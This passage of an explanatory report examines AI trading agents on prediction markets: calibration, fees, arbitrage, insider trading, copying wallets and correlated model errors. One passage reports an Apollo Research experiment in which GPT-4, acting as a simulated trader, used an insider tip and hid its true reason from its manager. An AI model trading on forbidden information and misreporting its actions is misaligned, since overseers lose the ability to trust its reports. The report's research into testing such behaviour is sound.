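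The size of each bet matters just as much. Wang and colleagues replayed Raven-Agent's past forecasts under different betting rules. Betting a flat $10 on each of 58 trades lost 10.7%. Betting more where the forecast differed most from the price lost 55.5%, because many of the largest differences were the model's own mistakes. Raven-Agent's full set of rules, which dropped doubtful trades and then varied the stakes, made 15.9%, or $131 on 42 trades. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than always answering 50%. Wang and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the profit could easily be luck, since it was small and the forecasts were poor.

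### Overconfidence, over-reaction and costs

Overconfidence is especially damaging when it determines the size of a bet. Under the Kelly rule, a standard formula for maximizing long-run growth, a trader who believes the probability is *p* and pays *q* stakes the fraction (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) of the account. At a price of 60 cents, a trader who believes the probability is 70% stakes a quarter of the account, and one who believes it is 90% stakes three-quarters. If 70% is correct, the overconfident trader bets three times as much as the rule recommends.

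*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) introduced KalshiBench, which tested models on 300 questions from Kalshi. All of the models were overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 39.5 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, which wrote 26 times as much text as Claude. Only Claude did better than always answering 40%, the rate at which the events happened. The reported scores imply Brier scores of about 0.23 for Claude and 0.43 for GPT-5.2. In Prediction Arena, though, GPT-5.2 lost less money than Claude. The two tests used different questions and possibly different settings, but the reversal fits the other evidence that calibration alone doesn't determine which models make money.

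An agent's own account of its confidence or its risks is a poor guide to what it will do. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of research on trading agents, conclude that the agents' stated confidence is miscalibrated and treat it as a claim to test. Before 45% of their trades, Barton and colleagues' agents stated how far the price could move before the exchange would forcibly close the position, but they bet as much on these trades as on others. Forced closures followed 5.8% of the trades with such a statement and 1.2% of those without. Alpha Arena, a contest run by nof1, gave six models $10,000 each of real money to trade crypto derivatives. Barton and colleagues point out that it publishes profits and losses but not how the software around the models affected their decisions.

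The same agents also chased recent price rises. They opened positions after a rise of more than 0.75% in an hour about two and a half times as often as they would have by trading at random times, yet prices showed no clear tendency to keep rising over the next four hours. The agents chased rises partly because the software showed each of them a list of the three biggest gainers. The third-biggest gainer was 1.75 times as likely to be chosen as the fourth, which was not on the list. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), which ranks 21 models by the return on $500 Polymarket accounts and on separate stock accounts, gives its stock traders similar information, in the form of daily price changes and headlines. Showing whether a model over-reacted requires comparing what it saw, what it did and where the price went next, which a ranking by return doesn't do.

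Frequent trading adds costs. Spreads in event markets are often 2 to 5 cents, according to Zhang and colleagues. An agent that buys at 50 cents and immediately sells at 48 loses 2 cents to the spread and 3.5 cents to Kalshi's general fees, a total of 11% of its stake. The models in Prediction Arena closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before settlement, so they often paid trading costs on both the purchase and the sale.

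*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) tested trading agents by replaying recorded Kalshi order books for four events, with $1,000 for each event. An agent running GPT-4.1 nano, a small and now old model, lost 2.77%, while a program that traded at random lost 0.13%. Most of the difference came from how much each one traded. The model traded 2,077 contracts and lost an average of 5.3 cents on each, while the random program traded only 83 and lost 6.2 cents on each. A fixed-rule bot that bought after unusual price falls and sold after unusual rises made 1.67%. It mainly posted offers and waited, which cost a quarter as much in fees as accepting existing offers, but nearly all its profit came from a single bitcoin event.

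### What would support a seller's claim

Companies that sell trading agents have a reason to publicise their best results. The number of trades that Valory disclosed for Polystrat shows that people used the agent, but not that they made money. To support a claim of profit, a seller would need to list every wallet that has run the agent, including those whose owners stopped using it, with all deposits, withdrawals, fees and open positions. A single winning trade is weak evidence, because anyone who buys enough contracts at 5 cents will eventually multiply a stake by 20.

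A seller's claims about an agent's record on Polymarket would be easy to check because trades there are public. Wang and colleagues published the address of Raven-Agent's wallet, so anyone can verify its $53.92 profit, though 20 predictions are far too few to show skill. A seller who listed wallets would still need to fix a start date and a rule for when to stop counting. Grok 4.20 did make a profit early on Kalshi, but customers who joined after seeing it would have lost a fifth of their money.

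### From one agent to many

Zhang and colleagues kept their agents' positions small relative to the market, so that they could not materially affect prices. This gives a cleaner test of a single agent, but it doesn't show how the agent would perform if thousands of people used it. Suppose a contract is really worth 64 cents, and sellers offer 1,000 contracts at 60 cents, 1,000 at 63 and 1,000 at 66. An agent that values the contract at 70 cents buys the first 1,000 and can expect to make $40, as could any copy tested alone. But if a second copy arrives a moment later and buys the next 1,000, it can expect to make only $10, and a third copy that buys the last 1,000 can expect to lose $20.

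Something like crowding happened among the real-money accounts that Barton and colleagues studied. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same crypto token within one hour, with purchases peaking at 441 a minute. Of the 908 accounts that had bought a token on its launch day, 82 still held it when the researchers measured, and 89% of those were losing money. The accounts' holdings also grew more alike over the three weeks. All the accounts ran the same model on similar information, so the episode doesn't show how agents built on different models would behave.

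A thousand agents that each lose money can still push a price far from the true probability, and their losses go to whoever learns to trade against them. Prediction Arena could not have detected such a distortion, and it lists a market made up entirely of AI agents as future work.

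## Speed, arbitrage and private information

Suppose a contract on whether one country will bomb another by Friday trades at 20 cents. A program could profit from information in four ways. It could read the official announcement and buy before other traders react. It could buy the same contract for Sunday at 18 cents and sell the Friday one at 20, since a strike by Friday is also a strike by Sunday. It could buy because its owner works for the air force and knows the date. Or it could detect that a new wallet has spent $50,000 on Yes and copy the purchase. These trades can look alike in the public record, but they differ in who loses money, how the price changes and whether anyone has done wrong.

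### Reacting first to public news

Traders following a live game see it at slightly different times. A spectator in the arena sees a basket as it happens, television viewers see it after production and transmission delays, and people watching an internet stream usually see it later still. Suppose a basket raises the value of Yes to 55 cents, but a maker watching a stream still offers it at 40. Anyone who already knows the score can buy and gain 15 cents per contract at the maker's expense. According to NPR's *TV antennas and Super Bowl rehearsals* (2026), some traders buy TV antennas to get a lead of only a fraction of a second in markets on which words a speaker will use.

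Faster trading makes the price accurate sooner, though a few seconds rarely matter to someone who wants a forecast. Market makers who expect to lose money to faster traders widen their spreads, so slower traders also pay through worse prices.

Venues try to protect makers by holding a taker's order before matching it, which gives makers time to withdraw an outdated offer. Polymarket does this in some live sports markets, and the taker can't cancel while the order waits. In May 2026, Polymarket gave the delay as one second. A one-second delay helps a maker with a fast data feed, but not one whose stream is ten seconds behind. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025) reports that Crypto.com imposed a three-second delay on customers' sports orders and exempted its market makers, who are often professional traders.

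Prices take time to fully absorb public news. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) compared live Kalshi prices for basketball games with a statistical model of each team's chances. When the model's probability moved by 10 percentage points in a minute, the price moved by about 6.4 points in the same minute. In thinly traded markets, the price kept drifting in the model's direction afterwards. A trader with a good model could profit from that drift without being the fastest.

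The gap can be much larger when the news is public but obscure. During the count in Brazil's 2026 presidential election, event contracts stood at 70 to 73 cents while a public live projection put the probability at 99.8%, according to *Reading the Count* (2026). If the projection was right, a buyer at 72 cents could expect to make about 28 cents per contract before fees. Even with a 5% chance of losing the whole stake to a contested result, the expected profit would have been about 23 cents. The paper suggests several explanations but can't test them. One is that the projection appeared on a Portuguese-language site with a small audience, while Brazil blocked both Kalshi and Polymarket. An agent that monitors sources in every language around the clock could close such gaps, which would improve the forecast far more than making a sports trade one second faster.

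Few people would say that reading public information quickly is wrong. Chester Spatt, a finance professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that he wasn't sure such advantages were bad, and noted that traders in the 1600s used telescopes to get early news of ships' cargoes. The stronger complaint is about venues that sell or grant some traders a head start, because other customers may not know they are trading against someone who has one.

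### Prices that do not add up

Arbitrage means buying a combination of contracts that is certain to pay more than it costs. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and Yes contracts on them cost 40, 35 and 20 cents. A set of all three costs 95 cents and pays a dollar whoever wins. A trader who buys 100 sets spends $95 and gains $5 without needing to predict the winner. Kalshi's general fee would take $4.40 of that, and the trader would have to wait for the market to resolve to collect the remaining 60 cents.

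The profit is certain only if all three orders fill. Suppose the trader buys the first two contracts at 40 and 35 cents, and then a poll raises the third candidate's price from 20 to 30 cents. Buying the third contract would now bring the total cost to $1.05 for a payout of $1, a loss of 5 cents. Keeping only the first two would gain 25 cents if either of those candidates wins and lose 75 cents if the third does. If the third candidate has a 30% chance of winning, the expected loss is also 5 cents. This risk is systematic, because the order that fails is often the one for the contract that other traders have just found a reason to buy.

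The losers are those who sold the contracts too cheaply, perhaps because each was looking at only one candidate. Arbitrage makes prices consistent but not necessarily accurate. Prices of 45, 35 and 20 cents add up to a dollar even if the third candidate is the likely winner. Arbitrage also doesn't seem wrongful, since the trader relies only on offers that everyone can see.

When Yes prices add up to more than a dollar, the trader buys No on every candidate instead. With three candidates, the No contracts pay $2 in total, because two candidates must lose. On Polymarket, the trader can exchange the complete set for $2 immediately, but Polymarket offers no such exchange for a complete set of Yes contracts across several outcomes. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, replayed order books from sampled hours in April and May 2026.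 They found that the Yes side was too cheap in 2,098 episodes and the No side in only 36. Of the 624 episodes they timed, 59% lasted at least 50 minutes. Traders apparently leave some small profits alone if collecting them means tying up money until the event.

Prices can also differ between venues. During the 2024 US presidential election, prices on Kalshi and Polymarket never fully converged, according to *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026). The two contracts defined the event differently, so Polymarket's Yes paid whenever Kalshi's did and in some other cases. Buying Yes on Polymarket and No on Kalshi therefore guaranteed a payout of at least a dollar. A program that matched the contracts by title and bought No on Polymarket and Yes on Kalshi could have lost both bets.

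### How much arbitrageurs have made

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) contains the best-known estimate, which is that traders extracted $39.6 million through arbitrage in Polymarket markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. The researchers took 86 million executed bids recorded on the blockchain and grouped each wallet's trades into windows of 950 blocks. They put that at about an hour, though at Polygon's usual two seconds per block it is closer to half an hour. When a wallet's trades covered every outcome of a question within a window, they compared the cost with the guaranteed payout.

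Traders made about $10.6 million by buying Yes and No on a single question for less than a dollar combined, or by selling the pair for more. They made another $29 million on questions with several exclusive outcomes, like the election above, mostly by buying No. They made only about $95,000 by combining positions across separate questions, such as who would win and by how much. The most successful account made $2 million in 4,049 transactions, and the top ten accounts made about a fifth of the total. The number of trades suggests that bots ran some of the accounts, but the study didn't test for automation.

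The long window probably makes the total too high. If a trader buys Yes at 48 cents and then, after the news changes 20 minutes later, buys No at 45, the method records a risk-free profit of 7 cents, even though the trader took a risk in between. The total would also include the profit of a market maker whose bids for Yes and No both find sellers, although that profit is payment for making a market. Saguillo and colleagues also counted sets that left out unlikely outcomes, using estimated costs for the missing contracts, so some of those sets could still have lost everything.

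Gebele and colleagues calculated $291,424 for the same twelve months, less than 1% of the earlier figure. They required a trader either to assemble a complete set within ten minutes or to buy No contracts and convert them within about ten seconds. They excluded pairs of Yes and No on a single question, because the two share one order book and can't normally be bought together for less than a dollar. To check this, they examined 308 million messages from a week of trading and found 20 mismatches, all apparently glitches in the data feed. Their rules can instead undercount profit, because they miss traders who took 15 minutes to complete a set or reasonably skipped a candidate with little chance of winning. The true figure probably lies between the two, so the $40 million that IMDEA's team measured can't safely be described as risk-free profit.

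More recent opportunities look small. In Gebele and colleagues' data, the median profit on a conversion fell from about $1 in the period up to July 2024 to 8 cents by early 2026. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, followed 173 basketball games in February and March 2026 and found seven usable cases in which Yes and No together seemed to cost less than a dollar. These cases lasted a median of 3.6 seconds, about as short as they could measure, because they checked prices only every few seconds.

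One study found 290 arbitrage opportunities between the market on who would win a game and the market on the winning margin, mostly in the final minutes. The median return was about 1%. In more than three-quarters of these cases, a trader could buy only about 15 contracts on average, for a total profit of roughly 15 cents.

### Where private information begins

A trader can know something that others don't without having private information in the sense that matters here. NPR reports that Caden Booth, a 21-year-old from Cincinnati, flew to California before the 2026 Super Bowl and timed the singer's rehearsal of the national anthem from outside the stadium. It lasted 104 seconds, and he won many thousands of dollars betting on the anthem's length. Anyone could have made the trip, whereas a stagehand who bet on the same number would have been using information learned through a job, and probably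 breaking a duty to keep it secret.

Other cases are less clear. Brandon Fean, a teacher near Philadelphia, found unreleased sales figures in the code of a musician's website and used them to turn a $719 bet into $10,438. The figures were visible to anyone who looked, but the musician plainly hadn't meant to publish them.

Whoever sells to an insider loses, and the seller is often a maker who could not have known who was buying. If the purchase moves the price, the price becomes more accurate, which is the usual argument for tolerating insiders in prediction markets. But makers who fear insiders will quote worse prices to everyone or leave. An official who has bet on a decision may have a reason to change it, and a trade that reveals a planned attack could get people killed.

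US law prohibits deceptive trading on nonpublic information, and prosecutors have begun to bring cases. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) cites charges against a US soldier accused of using classified information to profit from prediction-market bets, and insider-trading charges against a Google employee.

Private information is worth more when a contract covers a narrower period. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (Michelle Kendler-Kretsch and David Szakonyi, Anti-Corruption Data Collective, 2026) compared 56 contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen. A Yes share cost 10 cents on average when the contract named a particular day and 43 cents when it covered more than a week. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet would make a profit of $9,000 on the single-day contract and about $1,325 on the longer one.

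### What successful longshot bets show

The same nonprofit group looked for insiders by examining longshot bets, which it defined as purchases of at least $2,500 by a single wallet within an hour, at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices are roughly right, such bets should win no more than 35% of the time. Of 66,425 longshot bets on Polymarket up to the first half of March 2026, 14% won. The rate was 25% in political markets and 52% in military and defence markets.

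Two further patterns suggest inside information. First, in markets decided by an institution, such as an army or a central bank, 18% of the wallets that made longshot bets won at least 90% of them, compared with 11% in election and opinion-poll markets, where no small group decides the result. Second, some wallets bet shortly before the event. On 21 June 2025, the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites after sending decoy aircraft to disguise the operation. Eight wallets had placed winning longshot bets on a strike by that day or one of the next two, mostly in the preceding hours, and together they made $1.8 million. Four of them won almost every bet and sold almost nothing before resolution, whereas an ordinary trader would often sell after a sharp rise to protect the gain in case the strike didn't happen.

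A high success rate is evidence of inside information, but it could have other causes. The public can misjudge an event, as in 2024, when many longshot bets on Donald Trump won because the markets had underestimated him. The bets are also far from independent, since the June strike alone settled 19 of them in the bettors' favour. A 52% success rate may therefore reflect a small number of surprising events.

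The timing evidence can also mislead, because a market on whether an attack will happen by the end of the month closes early only if the attack happens. Bets on Yes placed shortly before an early close therefore always win, even if people were betting on Yes at a steady rate all month. A better test would compare bets before an attack with bets on similar days when nothing happened.

The group's August 2026 study covered 78,496 longshot bets and sorted the 12,355 wallets that placed them into four types. The 556 wallets it called "Orcas" bet on only one or two kinds of market and won at least 75% of their longshots. The other types were 3,278 high-volume "Whales", 760 partly automated "Bots" and 7,761 "Small Fish".

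In military markets, 152 Orcas won more than $8 million between them. Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) gives their win rate as 97.2%. This is less striking than it sounds, because a wallet must have a high win rate to count as an Orca. If 1,000 people each make one bet with a 20% chance of winning, about 200 will win, and a search for wallets with a win rate above 75% will find exactly those 200. Selecting for wins also raises the Orcas' average return, which *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* reports as 132%.

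Facts that don't follow from the definition of an Orca are more useful. More than half of the Orcas placed their first longshot bet within two days of opening an account, and they converted their winnings into ordinary money more often than other longshot bettors did. That fits someone who joined Polymarket to trade on secret information, but it also fits a newcomer who bet on a war in the news, got lucky and left. The study gives investigators a short list of wallets to examine. They would usually need a subpoena to identify a wallet's owner, because the trail often ends at a company that pools thousands of customers' funds.

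### Copying wallets that seem to know

In markets on major military events, Orcas bought first and Whales and Bots followed, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective. It concludes that professional traders watch the blockchain for signs of insiders and copy them. The order of trades can't prove that, since the later buyers may have been reacting to the same rumours. Whales and Bots took most of the total profit from longshot betting even though their average returns were −2% and −1%. This could happen if a few very large accounts won and many others lost.

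Copying a stranger's trade can be profitable even if the stranger is probably not an insider. Suppose a contract is worth 20 cents on public information, and a suspicious purchase pushes the price to 30 cents. Let *s* be the chance that the buyer knows the event will happen. The contract is then worth *s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) dollars, which exceeds 30 cents if *s* is more than 12.5%. If the price has already reached 60 cents, *s* must be more than 50%, so late copiers need much better evidence than early ones.

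When the copied wallet's owner has private information, copying moves the price towards the truth faster, at the expense of sellers who haven't noticed the wallet. Copiers push the price away from the truth if the owner was guessing, and they usually lose money themselves. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective describes copying as legal but objects mainly that it amplifies leaks, because a foreign army can watch the same public record. For that reason, the group wants an outright ban on the markets most open to insiders.

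Copying ordinary successful traders looks harder than copying an insider. In October 2026, Jia and Sun built a system that monitored wallets with a history of profit and tried to copy their trades within five minutes, at $1 each. Of its 20 real purchases, 13 cost more than the original trader had paid, five cost about the same and two cost less. The system spent about $20 and lost $3.04.

A simulated version made $44.18 on 283 purchases, but one bet on the cryptocurrency ether made $56.07, and the rest lost $11.89 overall. Twenty small trades are too few to establish that copying fails, but they show the usual cost of buying after someone else has taken the cheapest offers. These wallets were chosen for past profits rather than suspected private information, so the test doesn't establish whether copying Orcas would be profitable.

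### What AI agents add

A fixed-rule bot can flag suspicious wallets without a language model. It can check the size and price of every purchase and the age of the account against set limits, and copy the trade within seconds. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective reports that some traders already use AI bots designed to detect possible insiders and alert people to their bets. A language model could also look for an explanation of the trade by checking what the wallet has bought before, what the contract's rules require and whether any public news accounts for the purchase. That would help distinguish traders who are well informed by public sources from those with private information.

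Jia and Sun's system attempts this with several agents that run the same Qwen model in different roles. In one case, it examined a $443 bet on JD Vance winning the 2028 Republican nomination, about three and a half times the wallet's usual stake. The agents found a news report that Erika Kirk had endorsed Vance. One agent, assigned to challenge the others, pointed out that the endorsement was personal and did not come from the organisation Turning Point USA. That correction makes the explanation more accurate, but it can't show that the wallet's owner had seen the news or traded because of it.

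Language models can also search for arbitrage between questions that a person would be unlikely to compare. Saguillo and colleagues tried this with a DeepSeek model on 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US elections. The model marked 1,576 pairs as logically linked, but after an automatic filter and a manual check, only 13 met the definition needed for arbitrage. A common mistake was to treat winning a swing state as settling who won the presidency. Current models would probably make fewer such errors, but an agent that traded on every link without checking it could still lose money on trades it had classified as arbitrage.

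An agent can also receive inside information itself. An operator might type a secret into its instructions. Or an operator might connect it to a work inbox so that it can follow the news, forgetting that the inbox also contains confidential plans. The agent could then trade on those plans without anyone asking it to.

An experiment with GPT-4 in 2023 showed how this could happen. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, set the model up as a stock trader in a simulated company. They pressured it to improve results and gave it a tip about a coming merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it usually bought the shares anyway and hid the real reason in its report to its manager. The researchers had not instructed it to trade on the tip or to lie.

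GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the researchers built the scenario to make misconduct tempting, so the rate at which it traded on the tip is weak evidence of how often a current agent would do so on Kalshi or Polymarket. But the experiment still shows that an operator can't rely on an agent to report whether it used a tip. In their survey, Ren and colleagues similarly rank an agent's own reasoning as the weakest kind of evidence about a trade.

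A better test is to rerun the decision without the tip, leaving everything else unchanged. Because the same model can decide differently on identical inputs, the test needs many runs with the tip and many without it. If the agent buys in 45 of 50 runs with the tip and in 5 of 50 without it, the tip explains most of the purchases, whatever reason the agent gave. Only someone with the agent's saved inputs can run this test.

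## Shared errors among AI traders

Suppose a contract on whether a bill will pass by Friday is worth 40 cents, and ten agents with different owners all value it at 60. They may have read the same inaccurate article or run the same model, which overestimated how quickly the legislature works. The more often the agents are wrong together, the closer their ten valuations are to a single opinion.

### Common errors, herding and collusion

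Agents make a common error when they separately reach the same wrong answer, whereas a trader that herds sets aside its own information and follows other traders. Hansen and Lee (2025), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, define herding this way and distinguish it from collusion, which they describe as deliberate coordination. They also mention "spurious herding", an older term for traders who look like a herd only because their private information coincides.

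One can distinguish herding, common errors and tacit collusion by what would stop them. Herding would end if the agents could not see the price or one another's trades, but a common error would not. Tacit collusion would end if each agent stopped expecting its rivals to punish it for competing. The remedies also differ, since an operator can prevent some herding by making an agent write down its forecast before it sees the price, but this would not correct an error that every agent took from the same article.

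### How many independent forecasts a group is worth

Averaging many forecasts helps because some are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Shared errors don't cancel. To see how much this matters, suppose each of *N* forecasters makes errors with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*. The variance of the sum of the errors has *N* terms of *σ*² and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of *ρσ*². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average error:

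*σ*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)/*N*.

The average of *M* independent forecasts would have variance *σ*²/*M*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

*M* = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

If the errors of ten agents have a pairwise correlation of 0.70, averaging their estimates reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.4 independent agents, since 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70) = 10/7.3. At a correlation of 0.40, the equivalent is 10/4.6, or about 2.2 independent agents. If each agent's error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, averaging ten independent agents reduces it to 3.2 points. Averaging ten correlated agents reduces it only to 6.8 points at a correlation of 0.40 and 8.5 points at 0.70.

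When agents' errors are correlated, adding more agents soon stops making their average forecast much more accurate. Suppose each agent's error has variance *σ*² and any two agents' errors have correlation *ρ*. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) split the variance of the average of *N* agents into two terms in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. The first, (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N*, shrinks as the group grows, but the second, *ρσ*², doesn't. A group of any size is therefore equivalent to at most 1/*ρ* independent agents.

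| Correlation | 3 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The formula assumes that all forecasters are equally good, every pair is equally correlated and each forecast has the same weight, but a market gives more weight to traders with more money. The formula also doesn't account for any error that is the same on every question. If every agent sets every probability 10 points too high, the average will be 10 points too high, even if the rest of their errors are unrelated. A high effective number doesn't make a group accurate either, since ten independent but careless forecasters can do worse than one good one.

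### Ten copies of one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation in a simulated market. Ten agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, bet on 50 two-answer quiz questions. Each agent started with $100 and kept its winnings from one question to the next. Over three rounds, the agents took turns in random order, looked at the current price, chose an answer and stated their confidence. If an agent's confidence exceeded the price of its answer, the program bet a share of the agent's money equal to the difference. For example, an agent that was 95% confident in an answer priced at 50 cents bet 45% of its money.

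This market had no order book. The agents traded with an automatic market maker that set prices by the logarithmic market scoring rule, a formula from the economist Robin Hanson. If traders hold *q*₁ contracts on the first answer and *q*₂ on the second, the rule calculates

*C* = *b* ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*)),

and a purchase costs whatever it adds to *C*. The price of the first answer is e^(*q*₁/*b*) divided by the sum inside the logarithm. The constant *b*, here 100, determines how much money it takes to move the price. Starting from 50 cents, 100 contracts on the first answer cost $62.01 and raise its price to 73 cents. The next 100 cost $81.37 and raise it to 88 cents. A trader who wants the highest expected profit should buy until the price equals its own probability, because any further contract would cost more than the trader thinks it is worth. The simulated agents followed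 the simpler betting rule instead.

The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten agents provided only about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. In markets of 5 to 40 agents, the effective number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.41 and 1.48. Market accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6%, compared with 70.2% for one agent answering alone.

The ten-agent market tested by Begin and colleagues was probably about as accurate as a single agent, as an effective number near 1 would suggest. They conclude that the market did worse, with a score of 67.6%, but the gap is smaller than the margin of error. The paper also gives the same 67.6% for a market in which one of the ten agents had instructions to bet against the truth. Two other runs with ten honest agents scored 68.0% and 70.4%.

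Most of the correlation came from shared errors, since Llama agents that answered separately still had a correlation of 0.59. Some of it might also have come from agents following one another, because they could see the price.

For copies of one model, the correlation mainly measures how consistently the model repeats itself. If the model gets question *i* wrong with probability *wᵢ*, and *w̄* is the average of these probabilities, two separate runs have an error correlation of Var(*w*)/(*w̄*(1 − *w̄*)). If it fails 10% of the time on half the questions and 90% of the time on the other half, the correlation is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. Two people with those same error rates on each half of a test would show the same correlation, even if they had never met. This experiment used TruthfulQA, a quiz made up of questions that tempt people to repeat popular misconceptions. Such questions are probably less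 common in a typical list of event contracts.

### Whether preference training is to blame

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, a late stage in making a chatbot. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers. They then train it on pairs of answers, one marked as better, to favour answers like the better one. The researchers compared published versions of the same models from before and after preference training.

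In the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3 family, preference training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter model. In a pair of models from Princeton, it rose from 0.18 to 0.64. This larger rise is harder to interpret because the earlier model got only 54.3% of the answers right, barely better than guessing, and random guesses are uncorrelated.

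These comparisons are good evidence that preference training makes a model more consistent from run to run. They don't show that it makes different companies' models more alike, because each correlation was between runs of one model. Greater consistency can also come with better answers, as it did for the larger Tulu model, whose accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.1% during preference training.

Across four small models (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM), the average correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Question difficulty can't explain the gap, since all the models answered the same questions. At a correlation of 0.40, ten agents that all run different models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. If five agents run Llama and five run Qwen, 20 of the 45 pairs share a model, and the equivalent falls to about 1.9.

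Cheaper methods reduced the correlation nearly as much. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Varying how much randomness each copy used lowered it to 0.45, but accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points.

### Three companies' models on real questions

Correlation between different companies' models matters more in a market where each operator picks its own model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs, averaging 0.77. Some answers may have been in the models' training data, but the average was 0.78 after Spiro removed the 27% of questions on which all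 three models were extremely confident and right.

Spiro concludes that the three models act as a single oracle and puts their effective number of independent models at about 1.3. The formula gives 1.2 for three models, and 1.3 is the maximum for any number of models at this correlation.

The correlation between two models' errors is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Both models' errors on a question therefore include the same outcome, and this alone makes them correlated. Suppose two people forecast fair coin flips, and each forecast is 0.5 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each person's error has a variance of 0.26, with 0.25 from the coin and 0.01 from the noise. Only the coin is shared, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, although their mistakes are unrelated.

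The effective number is correct in the narrow sense that averaging the two forecasts hardly reduces the total error, nearly all of which comes from the randomness of the coin flip. But it is a poor guide to whether a market would set the right price. The average forecast of a thousand such forecasters would be almost exactly 50%, even though their effective number would be only 1.04.

Luck probably explains only part of the 0.77 correlation Spiro found between the models' errors. The Metaculus community forecast had a Brier score of 0.084, while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. If the community's whole score came from unavoidable uncertainty, models with independent mistakes would still have a correlation of about 0.5. The rest could come from shared misjudgements, since all three models set probabilities too high on average, by 7 to 14 percentage points. It could also come from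 missing information, since the models saw only each question and its background, while people on Metaculus could follow the news.

Spiro compares the 0.77 with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reported among human forecasters. A fairer comparison would apply the same formula to people and models answering the same questions with the same information. A platform would also need such a baseline to monitor its effective number of forecasters.

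### Stock calls in a rising market

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports an even higher correlation in live stock picks. It uses daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. All three models made a call on the same stock on the same day 189 times. They all chose Buy in 97.0% of these cases in calm markets and in 95.6% after the market had fallen. When calls were scored by whether the stock moved in the predicted direction over about a month, the models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent ones.

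Models that nearly always choose Buy will have correlated errors whatever their reasoning, because most of their errors will be on the stocks that fall. Suppose two programs each choose Buy independently at random 97% of the time, and 60% of stocks rise. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.88. Zhang also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what the frequency of Buys would produce by chance. It averages 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models therefore agreed more than chance would predict, but much less completely than one would think from the 0.96 figure.

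The selection of cases also hides disagreement. DeepSeek issued 205 Sells in 746 calls, but only six of the 161 three-way calls that Zhang classifies by market conditions and outcome included a Sell from any model. A Hold didn't count as a call, so a day on which DeepSeek issued a Sell and Claude issued a Hold was left out.

The reluctance to sell still matters because a thousand investors who followed these models would mostly have bought the same stocks and kept them as prices fell. In calm markets, the unanimous Buys were right 61.9% of the time, while 53.2% of all the stocks rose, so the agreement may have carried some information. But the majority vote was right 59.9% of the time overall, about the same as the average model.

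Comparing models' decisions rather than their accuracy keeps the outcome out of the calculation. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 invented trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, recent price changes and analysts' opinions. They subtracted the part of each order that the gap explained and compared the remainders. Averaging across models could remove only about half of the variance in the remainders, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5. At that correlation, however many such models trade, they are equivalent to at most about two independent traders.

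Pairs of more capable models were more alike, and coming from the same company made no detectable difference. If this holds more widely, an operator who switches to another company's best model may gain little independence. But the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so a couple of unusual models could have produced the pattern.

### When agreement helps the price and when it hurts

Similar traders can make a price more accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one asset whose true value started at $100, jumped to $120 and then dropped to $90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the others were language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Gemini model). As the researchers replaced more of the random traders with language models, the price followed the true value more closely. When all the traders were language models, the price differed from the true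 value by an average of about $1.30 to $2.10. This accuracy is unsurprising because the program showed each model an estimate of the true value.

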